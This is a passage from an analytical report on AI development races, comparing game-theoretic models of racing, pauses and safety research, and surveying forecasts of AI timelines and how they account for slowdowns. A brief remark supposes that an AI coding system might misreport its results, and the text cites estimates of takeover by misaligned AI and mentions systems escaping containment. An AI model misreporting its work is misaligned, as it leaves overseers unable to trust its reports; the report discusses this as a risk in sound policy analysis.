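In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result, but the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how able a rival is, and can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how fast a rival is moving, and can respond by speeding up, which discourages the rival from trying. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust and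 make agreements harder to reach.

An evaluator could in principle confirm to rivals that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how its best models score. This would give rivals useful knowledge with little of the harmful kind. Companies with trade secrets to protect would probably prefer it too.

### Racing for a prize

Many people expect AI development to have something like a finish line, with a large reward for whoever reaches it first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models such a race and tries to measure how much the race speeds up development. It covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can fully automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout.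 A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stood to gain.

To see how much delay a developer will accept, let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which one more month of development lowers the cumulative hazard. Suppose one developer speeds up enough to arrive a month before its rivals.

1. It adds V/N to the industry's hazard, because its own work accounts for one Nth of the total.
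2. It gains r, the monthly discount rate, by getting its payoff sooner.
3. It improves its odds of winning the prize. A month's head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^κ, so in a level race its chance of winning rises by about κ(N − 1)/N². If π is the share of the industry's total stakes that goes to the winner, this raises the developer's expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N.

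The developer stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the two gains. Multiplying everything by N gives the *racing hurdle*:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A rule that sets the same research share for all developers has a much lower threshold, V = r, because it is based on the whole hazard rather than 1/N of it, and because no developer improves its odds when all arrive together.

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. The racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, so a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it improves everyone's chance of survival by about a twelfth, for example from 25 to 27 percent. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, so an improvement from 25 to 25.06 percent would be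 enough.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly pauses capability research. Development still finishes because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless. After 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold, so even 0.06 percent of it is more than a developer owned at the start. Companies that could hardly use new chips for research might not keep buying them at that rate, which would make the wait longer.

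The prize and the hazard that developers ignore multiply each other's effects, so the share of the risk attributed to the prize depends on which is removed first. In the table, removing the prize alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement from removing both. If each developer first had to count all the hazard it created, the risk would fall to 33 percent with the prize still in place, and removing the prize would then account for only 39 percent of the total improvement.

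#### One developer's restraint

If one of the three developers cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Rivals tend to slow down when the prize is large compared with what the losers keep, and to speed up when it is small.

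Gan's model may underestimate how much one company's restraint would influence its rivals, because each developer in the model sets its pace only once and so cannot reward a rival for holding back. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, players tended to copy their rival's previous move.

Gan also finds that developers would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the hazard its research increased. In practice, developers delay publication and leave some findings out. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model omits.

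#### Where the numbers come from

The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. The prize plays a large role partly because of that choice, since the discount rate alone cannot explain racing so hard despite a 75 percent risk. Developers who thought the risk was much lower would race for a smaller prize. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data.

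Most other estimates of the danger are lower. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month. A common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent and stretches the takeoff period to about four years. Racing developers still move much too fast from their own point of view, but the gap in risk is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the model can explain a 50 percent research share without a prize.

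### How much protection a month buys

Better safety research speeds up the race in Gan's model but still lowers the risk. If each month of safety research gave 25 percent more protection, the risk at the old pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. They would lose about a quarter of the safety gain.

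Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If all developers had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower the risk to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which leaves each company free to choose its speed, to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

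Worse safety research would speed up the race too. If each month gave 25 percent less protection, waiting would achieve so little that developers would race at the highest share the model allows, and the risk would rise to 89 percent.

#### When slowing down adds risk

In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds state hazard, the risk that builds up the longer a dangerous situation lasts. Racing developers would therefore not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

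*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, October 2026) quantifies this using nearly the same model for a single developer. If safety research produces nothing, a rule that stretches the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months by limiting research raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by almost as much, because early models are not very dangerous and the developer has more chips when it resumes, so it passes through the most dangerous levels faster. The same pause started after about month 13 raises the risk. These results assume that speed does not affect total step hazard. If faster progress raises it, the early pause could raise the risk too.

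Even if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, the effect of a pause depends on when it happens. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff period. If a developer pauses for a month and then continues on the same path, the pause lowers total risk if it starts before about month 16 and raises it if it starts later. By then the current model is already very dangerous, and new knowledge can reduce only the little danger that remains. A developer that waits for alarming behaviour before pausing may therefore pause too late.

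#### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling, such as the cap the AI Futures Project has discussed, and that its country will not fall too far behind. Gan shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is.

In the model, safety knowledge S divides the hazard by e^S. Without any such knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492, which covers three companies together. To get under the ceiling, developers therefore need

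S ≥ ln 57 ≈ 4.05

Gan's central guess for the productivity of safety research, a, is 1. At a = 1, a month of ordinary safety work removes about a twelfth of all later hazard. Even if a developer used all its computing power for safety, S would grow by at most 0.236·a per month, so it would take at least 17.2/a months to reach 4.05.

At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and Gan assumes that a rival needs about a year to catch up, so the developer has 30 months at most. Building the safety knowledge takes 17.2/a months, where a is the productivity of safety research relative to the central guess. The developer can therefore keep both promises only if a is at least 0.57. If safety research is half as productive as the central guess, the knowledge takes more than 34 months to build, and no arrangement of pauses and slowdowns lets the developer keep both.

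A productivity of 0.57 may still not be enough, because this calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan describes one plan that keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. The developer spends a year entirely on safety research and then follows the original development path a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so it needs only an eighth of its computing power for that path and can put the rest into safety. If a is 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months. Few companies could survive that without public money. If a is certain to be at least 1, a less drastic plan with seven and a half months of learning is enough.

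A government can still promise either a ceiling on the monthly hazard or fixed dates, but not both. If it keeps the ceiling, the delay grows to about 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. If it fixes the dates, the risk becomes uncertain. Keeping to the ceiling can still leave a high risk, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The better results come from keeping the hazard well below the ceiling for most of that time.

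The central guess for the productivity of safety work is weakly supported. Gan derives it from a judgment by Lifland and colleagues that requiring safety cases would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, and treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause. Measuring how much a month of safety work achieves would help a regulator at least as much as another estimate of the overall danger.

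### Which assumptions divide the models

Faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but can speed up the race in Gan's. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a threshold below which nothing can go wrong, so faster safety progress lets careful firms grow faster without taking any risk. Gan's model has no safe level. Better safety research makes every level less dangerous, and developers give up some of that added safety to move faster. Real safety work probably has both effects. A secure computing system that no model can escape would act like Fudenberg and Koh's threshold, while training that halves the rate of misbehaviour would work more like safety research in Gan's model.

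The models also differ in whether the race ends. In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Gan's, one developer wins, and the losers cannot punish it for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete indefinitely, so a firm that abandons restraint faces a racing rival from then on. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects, the models in which the race ends are the better guide, and self-interest will do little to slow developers. If developers go on releasing competing models every few months, restraint is more likely. The events of 2026 look more like the second case, since developers answered each other's commitments within days, but companies may behave differently if they think the race is about to end.

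The models also differ in whose work creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable system, so a follower that catches up adds no risk, and a leader can safely wait for it. In Gan's model, each developer adds its own share of the danger. That seems more realistic when some companies are less careful than others, and it makes waiting for a rival less attractive.

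All these models assume that rivals agree about the size of the danger, but in practice they do not. In the example with cutoffs of 4 and 10 percent, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 2 percent a year and the other believes it is 8 percent. The first firm will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer that both paced, but if it knows the first will race, it does best to race too, because 8 percent is below the 10 percent at which slowing down alone is worthwhile. The less worried firm's belief therefore leads both to race. If tests that both firms trusted showed a hazard above 4 percent, the results could slow both down without any law, but a reassuring result would encourage both to race.

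## What forecasts of AI progress assume about slowdowns

A firm that thinks dangerous AI is two years away will behave differently from one that thinks it is twenty years away. Published forecasts could help such firms agree on the timing, but they don't all estimate the same date. Some estimate when developers could build a certain kind of system if only technical problems held them back. Others estimate when it will exist, which also depends on laws, wars, accidents, public anger and rivalry.

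A project can become technically possible long before anyone carries it out. In 1969, a task group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew told President Richard Nixon that the United States could land people on Mars in the 1980s. The group may well have been right about what was possible, but the government never paid for the mission.

Comparing the two kinds of forecast can therefore mislead. If one person says AI could do a job by 2030 and another says it will do the job by 2034, they may agree about the technology and differ only because the second allows for four years of delay. If both say 2034 but only one allows for delay, they disagree about the technology even though their dates match.

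In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He calls the time between AI reaching that ability and actually doing half of such jobs the *diffusion gap*, and estimates a 50 percent chance that it will be shorter than ten years. Regulation is only one cause of the gap, so his estimate does not show how much delay he expects from people's responses to danger.

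### What each group is forecasting

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the earliest dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes much later dates from a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and its date below comes from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI.

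| Source | Event | Forecast | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather "fire all their human researchers" than do without AI ones | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system "devised, tested, and publicly announced" | October 2032 | By July 2026 |
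| AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence: AI can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour: for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: a system on sale can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

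The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The wording of the question changed the date far more than any slowdown now under discussion would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

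According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI progress through 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. The report's examples of causes are technical, such as shortages of data or energy for a slowdown and AI that speeds up AI research for an acceleration.

### Which forecasts allow for a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecasts do not account for a slowdown, but this became clear only in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been vague. Their supplementary materials implied that they adjusted for non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but its headline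 omits this condition and says that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all.

AI Impacts also asks when a milestone will be feasible, and its 2023 results assumed that science would continue without disruption. That assumption rules out a catastrophe and arguably a long ban on research.

Metaculus asks when an event will happen, so a delay from any cause affects the answer. The developer has to announce the system, so a secret one would not count. The system must also assemble a model car, a kind of physical work that the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out.

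The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It did not tell them to ignore regulation, so their median date of 2050 should include whatever delay they expect. But that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent around 2057. The 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100 would include a permanent ban or a catastrophe that ended development.

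Different assumptions about slowdowns cannot explain most of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, which is mainly a disagreement about technology. The panel's figures imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance of a higher level of ability by a date more than a decade earlier. The AGI definition also requires the system to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and the panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. But a delay of a few years would still leave most of the gap.

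Few forecasters publish a probability for a pause. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought a forecast that assumes no slowdowns would be more informative than trying to judge how likely various slowdowns are. Such a forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to act, because it needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A company planning for what will actually happen has to add its own estimate of the delay.

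Forecasters could instead give a separate estimate for each condition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this for harms rather than dates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe over five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing one. With "pragmatic mitigations", they put only five above 10 percent. Their estimate for competition between developers or states fell from 16.6 percent to 10 percent or less, so they apparently thought people could reduce the danger from racing.

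### Reasons that forecasters give

Forecasters' written reasons could show how much delay they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary does not report how often panelists named regulation, catastrophe, public reaction or rivalry. It is therefore unclear how much delay is built into the 2050 date.

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in more detail, and the main reasons are technical. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An *Automated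 Coder* is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The four reasons given for the change all concerned METR's time horizons or the performance of new models.

Danger can also slow progress without anyone deciding to slow down. In the August update, Halstead suggested that poor alignment and judgement might become the bottleneck in automating coding. A company cannot hand all its programming to a system that misreports its results, even if it writes code quickly.

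### How far a slowdown could move the date

Lifland has used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of particular slowdowns. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer, presumably because there is time for more waits to add up. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the leading company kept to it throughout, would delay automated research by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay progress by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

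These effects are tiny compared with the technical uncertainty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August, the AI Futures Project added two methods that depend less on this parameter, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. A two-month delay would still have value despite the uncertainty, because it would give people roughly two more months whether the original date was early or late.

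To account for a larger response, a reader can combine a feasible date with rough probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system would be ready in exactly 2030 if nobody responded to the danger. There is a 40 percent chance of a two-year delay and, independently, a 30 percent chance that rivalry saves one year. The possible delay adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 years and rivalry removes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 years, so the expected date becomes half a year later.

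| What happens | Chance | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry saves a year, no delay | 18% | 2029 |
| Neither | 42% | 2030 |
| Both | 12% | 2031 |
| Two-year delay, no saving | 28% | 2032 |

The median date is still 2030, because there is a 60 percent chance that the system arrives by then. If the chance of a delay were 60 percent instead of 40, the expected date would move only another 0.4 years, but the median would jump to 2031. With a wide range of feasible dates instead of a single one, the median would move more smoothly, though not necessarily by the same amount as the expected date.

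The delay and the rush are unlikely to be independent, since one frightening incident could cause both. Their average effects would still add up, but the dependence could change the median date. If there is any chance of a permanent ban, the expected date is not finite, but the median still is as long as that chance is below 50 percent. This is a good reason for forecasters to publish medians and for readers not to add average delays to them.

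### Whether researchers want faster or slower progress

AI Impacts has also asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* reports much the same split for 2023, when three times as many researchers chose "much faster" as "much slower". Support for "much slower" rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent by the end of 2024.

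These answers predate the incidents of 2026. They probably underrepresent people at frontier developers, because AI Impacts found its respondents through published papers and those companies publish less than they used to. About 10 percent of those invited responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 respondents.

More recent surveys suggest greater support for slowing down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping such development. This may be the same survey, with the higher figure including those who wanted to stop. The sample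 of 103 is small and the question is different, so the comparison with 2024 is weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

Researchers' preferences are also a poor forecast of a pause, because most of them don't decide how fast a frontier developer moves.

### How past forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of being feasible moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups it reviewed had shortened their timelines in recent years.

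Forecasts whose outcomes are already known are a better test, because a group can shorten its estimates and still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In spring 2026, the institute's panelists expected the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

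Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. In 2025, he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94 percent by September. He blames his misses mainly on technical misjudgements. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that when scores rise by a constant factor, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

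Some forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Unexpected rivalry could explain part of the error, because it would have brought in more money and chips. Unexpected restraint cannot explain it, because restraint would have slowed progress. Nobody has worked out how much of the extra progress came from competition and how much from techniques that worked better than expected.

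Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more accurate. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. Forecasters seem to have underestimated what AI could do but not how quickly it would change the economy, which is another reason to consider the two questions separately.

The scenario AI 2027 overestimated how much the public and China's government would respond to AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put real progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's largest error was in how much attention the public would pay to AI, although Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead suspect that they chose a poor measure. The scenario also predicted that by the middle of 2026 China's government would have merged its companies' AI projects and given priority to acquiring chips, but the government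 had done neither.

Three months later, the technical forecast proved too slow as well. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The chance of that was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' August model. Lifland and colleagues updated the forecast by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These later dates deserve at least as much weight, because the February date relies on futures that were very unlikely in the August model and on an estimate that METR itself calls uncertain.

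The 2027 forecast may never get a fair test. It assumes no pause in AI development, but Lifland and colleagues published it partly to argue for one. If governments paused development and the predicted system did not appear in 2027, nobody could tell whether the date would have been right without the pause.
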